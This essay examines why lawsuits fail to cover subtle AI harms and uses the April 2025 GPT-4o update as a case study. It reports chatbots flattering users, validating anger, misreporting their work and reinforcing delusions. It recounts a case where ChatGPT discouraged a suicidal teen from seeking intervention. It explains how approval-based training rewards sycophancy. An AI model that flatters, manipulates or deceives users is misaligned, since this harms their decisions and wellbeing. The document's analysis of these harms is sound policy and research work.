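# Alignment failures that lawsuits miss, and the oversight that could cover them

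## What a lawsuit needs and which AI harms fail to supply it

AI alignment is the work of making AI models behave as their developers intend and in ways that serve the people they affect. A model that doesn't behave this way is misaligned. Some misalignment is easy to see, as when a model deletes a customer's files, but much of it is not. A chatbot may praise a bad plan because praise pleases the person who wrote it, shift a user's opinion without the user noticing, or give a slightly false account of what it has done. Over years, people who rely on such systems may come to reason less well on their own. The harm to each person can be slight or invisible even if the total across hundreds of millions of users is large.

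Legal systems deal with harmful products in two main ways. Advance regulation requires precautions, tests or disclosure before anyone has shown harm. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and injured people enforce it by suing. Tort law, which governs most such suits, already covers AI developers without any new statute, which is one reason many people hope it can keep them careful. Whether it can do so for less obvious kinds of misalignment depends on what a court requires before it will order anyone to pay. The rules below are from the United States, where each state has its own tort law, but the main ideas also apply in other common-law countries such as Britain and Canada.

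### How liability makes a developer careful

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) uses x for what a firm spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident given that spending, and h for the harm an accident does. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. A firm that never pays for accidents minimizes its own costs by spending nothing on care. If it must pay h after every accident, its expected cost is the same as society's, so self-interest leads it to choose the best level of care.

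Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 10% to 5%. The test prevents $2.5 million of harm on average, so a developer that expects to pay for the harm will run it. But if victims sue and win only one time in five, the developer's expected saving drops to $500,000, which is less than the test costs.

Shavell has a remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability. If a court holds the injurer liable with probability q, it can multiply damages by 1/q, here by five, to restore the incentive. This requires some cases to succeed, because if q is zero there is no judgment to multiply, and q is roughly zero for several of the harms discussed here.

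Under strict liability, a firm pays for every harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence, the usual rule, it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. In Shavell's model, both rules lead firms to take the right amount of care, provided the court sets the standard correctly. But only strict liability gives a firm a reason to limit how much of the activity it does, because a firm that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the harm that remains. This matters for products with very large audiences. If a carefully tested chatbot still does one cent of harm per conversation, a billion conversations do $10 million of harm, and under negligence a developer that took reasonable care owes none of it.

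### The steps of a claim

A person suing for negligence has to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damages, and the claim fails if any one is missing.

Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Duties are more limited for emotional and reputational harm. A person who has suffered only distress usually has to show something more, such as having been in physical danger, and states differ on what is enough. Courts also mostly refuse to allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money with no injury to a person or property, because one careless act can cause financial losses to an unlimited number of people. They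 make exceptions for some relationships, such as that between a professional adviser and a client. A user who is injured by following a chatbot's diet advice is therefore better placed to sue than one who loses money by following its investment advice.

Breach means that the defendant took less than reasonable care, and courts look for benchmarks to judge this. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give heavy weight to a failure to follow industry standards. A claimant who complains of flattery needs a comparable benchmark for how much agreement is too much, which is harder to specify than a charger's voltage limit.

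To prove causation, a plaintiff must first pass the but-for test by showing that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The second requirement, proximate cause, excludes unforeseeable and coincidental injuries. In Shavell's example, a tree fell on a speeding bus as it passed. The passengers would not have been hurt if the bus had not been speeding, but the bus company was not liable because speeding does not make trees fall. Human choice also complicates causation in AI cases. A user decides whether to act on a chatbot's advice, so a defendant can argue that the user would have made the same decision without it.

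Damages are the loss, valued in money. Courts sometimes leave out parts of a loss as too speculative, and they have particular trouble valuing losses that have no market price. Shavell gives the example of a family photograph album that burns in a fire. One owner would hardly miss it and another would grieve for years, and a judge has little evidence of how much it meant to its owner. A decline in someone's ability to judge an argument is even harder to value, because the person may not be able to say when it started or how good their judgment was before.

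A product-liability claim changes the second step but leaves most of the others in place. The claimant tries to show that the product's manufacture, design or warnings were defective, whereas a negligence claimant must show that the company was careless. For design defects, this is no longer strict liability, though people often describe it that way. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* traces the change to the 1998 Third Restatement of Torts, a guide for judges from the American Law Institute, which moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test that is closer to negligence. In effect, the court weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness and asks whether a safer alternative was reasonably available. A claim over flattery would then depend on whether the developer could have built a less flattering model while keeping what made it useful.

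A product-liability claim also requires the defective thing to be a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts, and the most common answer seemed to be that it does not, unless it comes inside a physical object. Judges have since faced this question in suits against chatbot makers. Even a ruling that software is a product would not help someone who has no identifiable injury, since product-liability law, too, compensates people for harm that a product did to them.

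### Standing, and the files nobody saw

Before a federal court looks at any of these steps, it checks that the person suing has standing. According to *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, that person must have an injury in fact that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a favourable judgment could redress. The injury must be concrete, meaning real and not abstract. Broken bones and lost money qualify easily. So do some intangible harms, though only if they closely resemble harms for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue, such as damage to reputation.

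The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2021. TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, had mistakenly labelled 8,185 consumers as potential terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent the misleading reports of only 1,853 of them to third parties, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*. All 8,185 sued under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives consumers a right to money damages. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only consumers concretely harmed by the violation could seek damages in federal court. The other 6,332 could not, because no lender had seen the false label in their files. The risk that someone might see it later did not entitle them to seek damages either, though Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* reports that, for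 the majority, a likelihood of future harm might support a request for an injunction (an order to stop).

Congress can forbid conduct whose harms tort law overlooks and grant every affected user a fixed sum, but it cannot turn every violation into an injury that a private person may sue over in federal court. Suppose it banned covert persuasion by chatbots and set the payment at $500. After *TransUnion*, a user whose opinions a chatbot had secretly tried to shift, but who could show no further consequence, might well be unable to collect in federal court.

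The constitutional limit binds only federal courts. State courts, which hear many tort and consumer cases, apply their own standing rules, some of them looser. A plaintiff with a state-law claim but no concrete injury may therefore do better in state court. But even where the plaintiff has standing, a negligence claim still requires damages in either court.

### Twenty injuries and no liable party

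Causation is hardest to prove when an injury also happens for other reasons. Depression, broken marriages and disastrous investments were all common before chatbots existed, so nobody can tell by looking at one case whether a chatbot caused it. Researchers can, however, compare how often these misfortunes happen to people who used the system and to people who did not. *INFERENCE*, a paper on methods for medical evidence in court, describes its basic step as moving from general causation (can the exposure cause this kind of injury?) to specific causation (did it cause this one?). This step treats the claimant as a randomly chosen member of the population that the researchers studied.

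The arithmetic uses the relative risk, RR, which is the injury rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. The probability of causation, the chance that one exposed person's injury was due to the exposure, is then

probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR.

In an invented case, 100 in every 100,000 people suffer a certain injury in a year without the chatbot, and 120 do with it. RR is therefore 1.2, and the formula gives 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. Counting gives the same figure, because 20 of the 120 injured users are extra, or one in six.

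In a civil court, a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. Each of the 120 people can show 17%. If the group rates are their only evidence, all 120 lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 20 injuries it caused. At these rates, 500 million users would mean 100,000 uncompensated injuries every year.

The result reverses when RR exceeds 2. Suppose 250 users in 100,000 are injured, against the same 100 without the chatbot. The probability of causation is now 60%, so all 250 can win, including the 100 who would have been hurt anyway, and the developer overpays. *INFERENCE* gives a relative risk of 25 for lung cancer in smokers, which makes the probability of causation 96%. When an exposure adds a modest number of cases to a common misfortune, RR is below 2 and the error always favours the defendant. Shavell describes an alternative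 in which each claimant collects a share of the loss equal to the probability of causation, so each of the 120 would receive a sixth, but this would change the ordinary rule.

The threshold of 2 has influenced American courts. The lawyer's blog Schachtman Law recounts that the first edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (1994), a guide for federal judges, set it out explicitly, and that defence lawyers in suits over toxic substances quickly took it up.

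The formula depends on assumptions that matter a good deal for chatbots. The exposed and unexposed groups must be alike apart from the exposure. If lonely people talk to chatbots more and are also more prone to depression, the raw comparison will count some of the effect of loneliness as an effect of the chatbot. The claimant must also be typical of the people in the study. And the exposure must not bring forward injuries that would have come later, or prevent some injuries while causing others. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. The first person dies early because of the exposure, and their twin dies later, but before the study ends. The second person and their twin both survive. The study counts one death among two exposed people and one among two unexposed, so RR is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although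 the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group.

So where the groups are comparable, the figure is only a lower bound on the true probability. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes confusing the two as a common fallacy. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a commentary on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, concludes that when the relative risk is below 2, group statistics alone cannot settle whether causation is more likely than not, but other evidence about the individual may still do so. Unlike cigarettes, chatbots often leave a transcript. If it shows the model urging a user towards the act that injured them, it is evidence about that user in particular and could support a claim that group statistics could not. A transcript of mild agreement over six months is much weaker evidence.

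### Five dollars each

Some losses are real and provable but never reach a judge. If a shopping assistant steers 100 million people towards slightly worse purchases and each person loses $5, the total loss is $500 million. No one sues over $5, because the court's filing fee alone would be many times that. The developer's chance of facing an individual suit is close to zero, so in Shavell's model it has almost no reason to spend money on prevention.

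The class action exists for this situation. One plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the combined claims are large enough to pay for lawyers and experts. It works well when the defendant did the same thing to everyone and the losses can be calculated from the defendant's records. If a company secretly added $5 to 100 million bills, one trial could decide all the claims.

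The shopping assistant is a worse fit. To certify a class for damages, a federal court must find that the questions the members share predominate over the questions that differ between them. For claims based on misleading statements, the main individual question is usually reliance, meaning whether the person acted on what they were told. One user followed the recommendation, another ignored it, a third had already decided to buy that brand, and a fourth lost nothing because they got a better product than they would have found alone. Sorting them out would take 100 million individual inquiries, which class actions are meant to avoid. Courts sometimes presume reliance when every member received the same statement, but a chatbot writes a different one for each user, so a plaintiff would have trouble showing that there was a common statement at all.

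Standing adds a similar obstacle. In *Cordoba v. DIRECTV*, a federal appeals court undid the certification of a damages class because individual questions about members' standing made it hard for common questions to predominate. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) treats a footnote in *TransUnion* that cites *Cordoba* as a sign that certification will become much harder. The blog's law firm represented DIRECTV, so the blog is not a neutral source, and the Supreme Court expressly left open whether every member must show standing before certification. But even a court that favoured class actions would face the cost of examining members' standing. Shavell makes the same point about pollution that affects millions of people, arguing that measuring damages victim by victim, even in a class action, is likely to cost more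 than other ways of controlling the harm.

### Four harms, and where each claim breaks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts or good advice support. Claims over it tend to fail on causation, because the user chose to act on an opinion they had asked for and liked, and people make bad decisions without any encouragement. A suit is possible if the user is physically hurt and the transcript is damning. Far more often, the user sends an angry message they should not have sent, or keeps a mediocre business plan for another year, and the claim would also lack significant damages.

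Covert persuasion is influence on someone's views by a system whose persuasive aim the person does not notice. The first obstacle to a lawsuit is the lack of a plaintiff, because a person whose opinion has moved normally experiences this as having changed their mind. Shavell observes that people may be unaware of harm from something odourless and invisible, such as some carcinogens, and that the state may then be a better enforcer than the victims. Even if the person does find out, a changed opinion is unlikely to count as a concrete injury, since it has no price and the new opinion may even be correct.

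Subtle deception, such as a misleading summary or a false report of work done, at least falls under fraud and misrepresentation, which are old grounds for a suit. But a fraud claimant must show reliance on the false statement and a resulting loss, and ordinarily also that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care. The defendant here is a company that may have had no idea what its model told the user. Often nobody relies on the falsehood, or someone notices it after an hour's wasted work. Such cases tend to fail for lack of reliance or damages, though the same behavior in a model might matter very much in another setting.

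Epistemic degradation is a decline in how well people, or a society, form beliefs, reason and keep their skills. It meets almost none of the requirements for a lawsuit. No one has a recognised duty to maintain strangers' judgment. The decline is slow and has many possible causes, including schools and smartphones. Harm to society as a whole, such as a narrower range of ideas in circulation, is not an injury to any one person.

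Official assessments also cover related concerns. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has one section on influence and manipulation and another on risks to human autonomy. Their inclusion shows that experts take these risks seriously, but not that any particular person has been injured.

If a court had a perfect record of everything that happened, and of what would have happened without the model, some claims that fail today would succeed. The court could pick out the 20 injured users from the 120, and the customers who really lost $5 because of the assistant. These people lack evidence, or a cheap way to present it. Other claims would still fail. The record might prove that a chatbot moved a woman from one candidate to another with selective but accurate statements, or that a student writes worse essays after three years of help. In most circumstances the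 court would still have no wrong to remedy, because tort law gives people no general right to form opinions without being manipulated or to keep their skills from declining.

Disclosure of a company's records, or a rule that shifts the burden of proof to the developer, can help people whose claims are hard to prove. Neither helps someone whose harm the law does not count as a wrong. For that, a legislature has to create a new duty or choose some instrument other than private suits. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the difficulty of proof when she lists the assumptions behind liability law, which are linear causation, demonstrable negligence, and an attributable defect. She also borrows a scheme from Louis Pauly that sorts risks by complexity and by how long they take to unfold. Insurers and courts cope best when the victims are identifiable and the loss is countable.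 Gradual, diffuse harms, typified by environmental degradation, are at the opposite end of the scheme.

The law has good reason to leave some harms unrecognised. People flatter and persuade each other all day, and few would want a court to award damages for it. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic, and no one owes compensation. Letting people sue over changed opinions would invite suits against newspapers, preachers and teachers. AI differs mainly in scale, since one company's training decision can alter the tone of conversations with hundreds of millions of people at once. That scale is a stronger reason for someone to monitor the total effect than for letting each person sue.

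### What the advocates of liability concede

Some of the clearest statements that lawsuits miss diffuse harm come from people who favour lawsuits. Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly that no one person's share is worth suing over or can be proved. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, yet in *The limits of liability* (2024) he accepts that it cannot realistically deal with structural harms or very long causal chains. He gives misinformation and election interference as examples that are unlikely to give rise to a claim, and suggests that other policies may have to cover such harms. Other limits he lists include safety research that goes underfunded because it benefits everyone, and governments that shield themselves from suit.

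Van der Merwe and colleagues rate tort law lower, as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. Weil (2024) rejects that ranking in a direct reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but they largely agree about diffuse harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the tort system is poorly equipped for damage to the information environment, which does not translate into physical injury or lost property, and that harm spread over many victims or jurisdictions is a practical obstacle. They conclude that "even a perfectly calibrated tort liability regime" would leave a good deal of wrongful behaviour under-deterred. Their three examples of suits that could plausibly succeed all end in property damage or stolen money: an escaped computer worm, a model that hacks bank accounts, and a criminal who builds a worm with a model's help.

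Neither side writes about flattery or loss of skill, so applying the concession to these harms is an inference. It seems a safe one, because a misinformation campaign at least has an author and false statements to point to, while slow damage to users' judgment may have neither.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that fear of liability can discourage a company from investigating its product's risks, because a written record of them may later help a plaintiff show negligence. This problem is especially serious when an effect appears only in comparisons across millions of users. Unlike the damage from a computer worm, which people will notice even if the company doesn't investigate, such an effect may be detectable only by the company that holds the usage data. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks.

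All this fits an older analysis, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), which gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The case for regulation strengthens as the authority's knowledge improves, as the harm grows relative to the injurer's assets, and as suits become less likely. Shavell argued that existing practice broadly followed this logic, leaving ordinary accidents to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

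For the four AI harms, the most important consideration is the chance that the developer escapes suit, which strongly favours regulation. Ability to pay matters less than it does for catastrophes, since the largest developers could cover many moderate judgments if anyone obtained them. Running costs don't clearly favour either approach. Liability costs little when nothing goes wrong, because no one goes to court, whereas a regulator has to be staffed every year. But proving harm victim by victim across millions of users would cost far more than staffing a regulator. Knowledge favours liability, because developers know their models, training methods and users' behaviour much better than any agency does, and a regulator that knows less may forbid the wrong things.

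Shavell models this last problem formally in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge about the risk, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using the two together is generally better than using either alone. However, the argument for using both assumes that each helps reduce harm. Where victims are almost certain not to sue, nearly the whole burden falls on a regulator that does not know how large the harm is. An agency that cannot tell whether a chatbot's flattery injures 2 or 200 of every 100,000 users will struggle to write a sensible rule about it, and it will not learn the number from court records.

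## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

In April 2025 ChatGPT's main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI revised several times a year. The company began releasing a new version on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to seem subtle and did not announce it. The new version flattered people conspicuously. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

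Users complained publicly. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The whole episode lasted about three and a half days, according to *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025).

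OpenAI published two explanations of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but not how many of them had used the flattering version. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May and described the company's training and testing in far more detail. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025), who had found the first explanation thin, compared the second to the reports engineers write after an outage.

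### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

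Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealized model, the chance of an answer after training is proportional to

(its chance before training) × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose that before this stage, the model agrees with a user's false belief one time in five. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one pick the agreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model then agrees 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5, even though the raters' preference is only 3 to 2. If the model had initially agreed only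 once in a thousand times, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for this tilt in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

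They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a rater with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that agrees with it. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, making much the same point. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, who were rating answers to their own prompts.

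OpenAI trains on several rewards at once, such as correctness and safety, and the weight on each affects the result. It says the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, and the thumbs reward scores agreement 2 points above a correction. With 90% of the weight on the primary reward and the rest on the thumbs reward, correction leads by 0.7 points. With 60% on the primary reward, agreement leads by 0.2 points, so training favors agreement even though neither reward has changed. Lambert suspects that the thumbs reward was also easy to over-optimize, since reinforcement learning tends to optimize whichever reward is simplest.

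Human approval probably does not explain all sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the copies from just before preference training scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as the copies from just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, many of the example answers used in the earlier stage came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human approval may have influenced that stage too.

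*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the human ratings directly. In three large datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one, and often the user was right. However, when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Raters in a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points. This difference fits the conjecture about people rating replies to their own prompts, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

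Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained to promote the value, and 36.9% of the time when the rules favoured its opposite.

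Something in the April update still caused the problem, since both versions of GPT-4o had been through the earlier stages of training and restoring the old one solved it. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to the thumbs signal, which is plausible. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

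### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI ran several kinds of check before a release. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure the model's maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see how it felt to use, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, an A/B test gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

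The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the A/B result should not have reassured anyone. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so it could be expected to do well on a test that relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI weighed this vague objection against favourable numbers and launched the update. Lambert thinks most researchers would do the same, because their job is to improve measured scores and overruling those scores on a hunch feels risky. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers.

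The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process tracked it, so the company had no measure of it to weigh against its other metrics. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process.

### What an ordinary user could have claimed

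Imagine a woman who asked ChatGPT that Saturday whether to send her brother an angry message. It told her that her anger was justified and that she should speak her mind. She sent it, and they stopped talking.

She would have more evidence of carelessness than most people who complain of flattery. OpenAI's published standard discouraged flattery, its testers had sensed a problem, and the company later described the launch as "the wrong call". A court looking for a benchmark of reasonable care could at least start with these facts.

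Causation would be harder to prove. The transcript would show how the model responded to her, and because OpenAI still had the previous version, an expert could give it the same prompt and compare the responses. Few plaintiffs can rerun events this way. But the comparison would show only how a less flattering model would have responded. She was angry before she opened ChatGPT and may well have sent the message anyway.

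She would also have to show a loss. A family quarrel is not a financial loss, and distress alone is seldom enough for a negligence claim. If she paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, four days of it cost her less than $3. Most users during those days were less affected than she was, because they only read some excessive praise. People have since sued OpenAI over deaths and delusions that they blame on GPT-4o, but those plaintiffs can point to an injury.

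Group statistics would not be enough to prove her claim either. Even if the update made rash decisions 10% more common that weekend, each person who made one could show only a 9% probability that the update caused it, far below the 50% threshold.

### Would anyone have noticed a smaller shift?

Public complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring ended the episode within days, far sooner than any lawsuit could have. The problem was caught this way because the change was large and sudden. Users all received it at about the same time and could remember how ChatGPT had talked the week before.

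An experiment suggests that users are poor at detecting less obvious sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the share of its arguments that supported the person's initial leaning from 62% to 77%. Participants did not know which version they had. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

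Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less, which is evidence against the idea that people always want more flattery. Their ratings would also be a very poor way to detect sycophancy, because a large change in what the chatbot said hardly affected how much people liked it.

If an update raised the rate of flattering replies from 20% to 27%, someone who asked ten questions would get about three such replies instead of two, and would have no reason to suspect a change. A company that graded about 600 replies from each version would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But it would have to be checking for flattery, and OpenAI's release process in April 2025 did not include such a check. A series of small updates could have made ChatGPT as flattering as the April update did, without any one change being noticeable enough for users to complain.

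### What OpenAI changed, and what researchers measured in 2026

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. No court or regulator required these changes, so the company is free to drop them.

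OpenAI has disclosed some of its later work. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed less sycophancy among the main advances. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental-health experts cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. By September 2026 the company was also testing for emotional reliance among users under 18, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

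Sycophancy persists across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant upward or downward trend in this imbalance since 2024.

Personalization can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes had this effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written to invite undeserved agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed before the message. Without the profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding it raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users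 who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than with those who welcomed it (14%).

Even recent models show high rates of sycophancy in longer conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 scenarios designed to detect it, with a simulated user applying pressure over five messages. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% of those the judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The scenarios are deliberately hard, so these are not the rates ordinary users encounter. Anyone setting a legal limit on flattery would also have to choose between tests that give very different figures.

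They would also have to decide how to handle coldness. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures in a separate set of scenarios about acknowledging users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced its sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making it colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. Anthropic describes a similar tension in Claude Sonnet 5, reporting markedly less sycophancy than in the previous Sonnet but adding a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

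## The lawsuits over chatbots that did reach court

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026. Plaintiffs' lawyers in such cases usually earn a fee only if they win, so they look for clients whose injuries a jury will recognise. The suits they file are therefore a fair guide to which chatbot harms a court can deal with.

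### What a transcript can prove

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, at 14. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange, the chatbot urged him to come home to it. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for wrongful death.

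In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, a finding that would have given the company a strong defence. Both rulings were on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the transcripts. Stan reports that courts have also rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

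Flattery is hard to classify under the judge's distinction between design and ideas. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. Praise for one user's business plan looks more like an expressed opinion, but a training process that makes a model praise nearly everyone's plan looks like design.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim damages for wrongful death on grounds that include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, quotes Adam's chat logs at length. ChatGPT told him that it would not try to talk him out of his feelings, helped him plan his suicide and wrote a note for him. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave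 it.

That exchange is unusually good evidence of but-for causation, because Adam was considering a step that might have saved him and the reply discouraged it. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. A jury would have to weigh one part of the transcript against another. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California has combined many of the suits against the company into one coordinated proceeding. When Florida retold Adam's story in June 2026, it still cited his parents' complaint rather than any court's findings.

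Because Allan Brooks survived, his suit is a better test of how minor an injury a court will consider. Brooks, a Canadian who had never finished high school, was musing about mathematics when ChatGPT told him that the most advanced thinkers were only beginning to grasp such ideas. Over the next weeks it convinced him that he had broken modern cryptography, prompted him to warn government agencies and suggested that a security agency was watching him. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

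These counts are stronger evidence than most plaintiffs have, since they show a pattern and not just a few bad replies. But Brooks's losses are harder to value than those of a bereaved family. They include distress and weeks of his life, which have no price, and a paid subscription that ChatGPT had told him he needed.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a related suit in San Francisco. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The law does not excuse a defendant because the victim was already vulnerable, but the plaintiff must still show that the model made things worse. A transcript records exactly what the model wrote and how the man replied, but it is much weaker evidence of how his illness would have developed without the chatbot.

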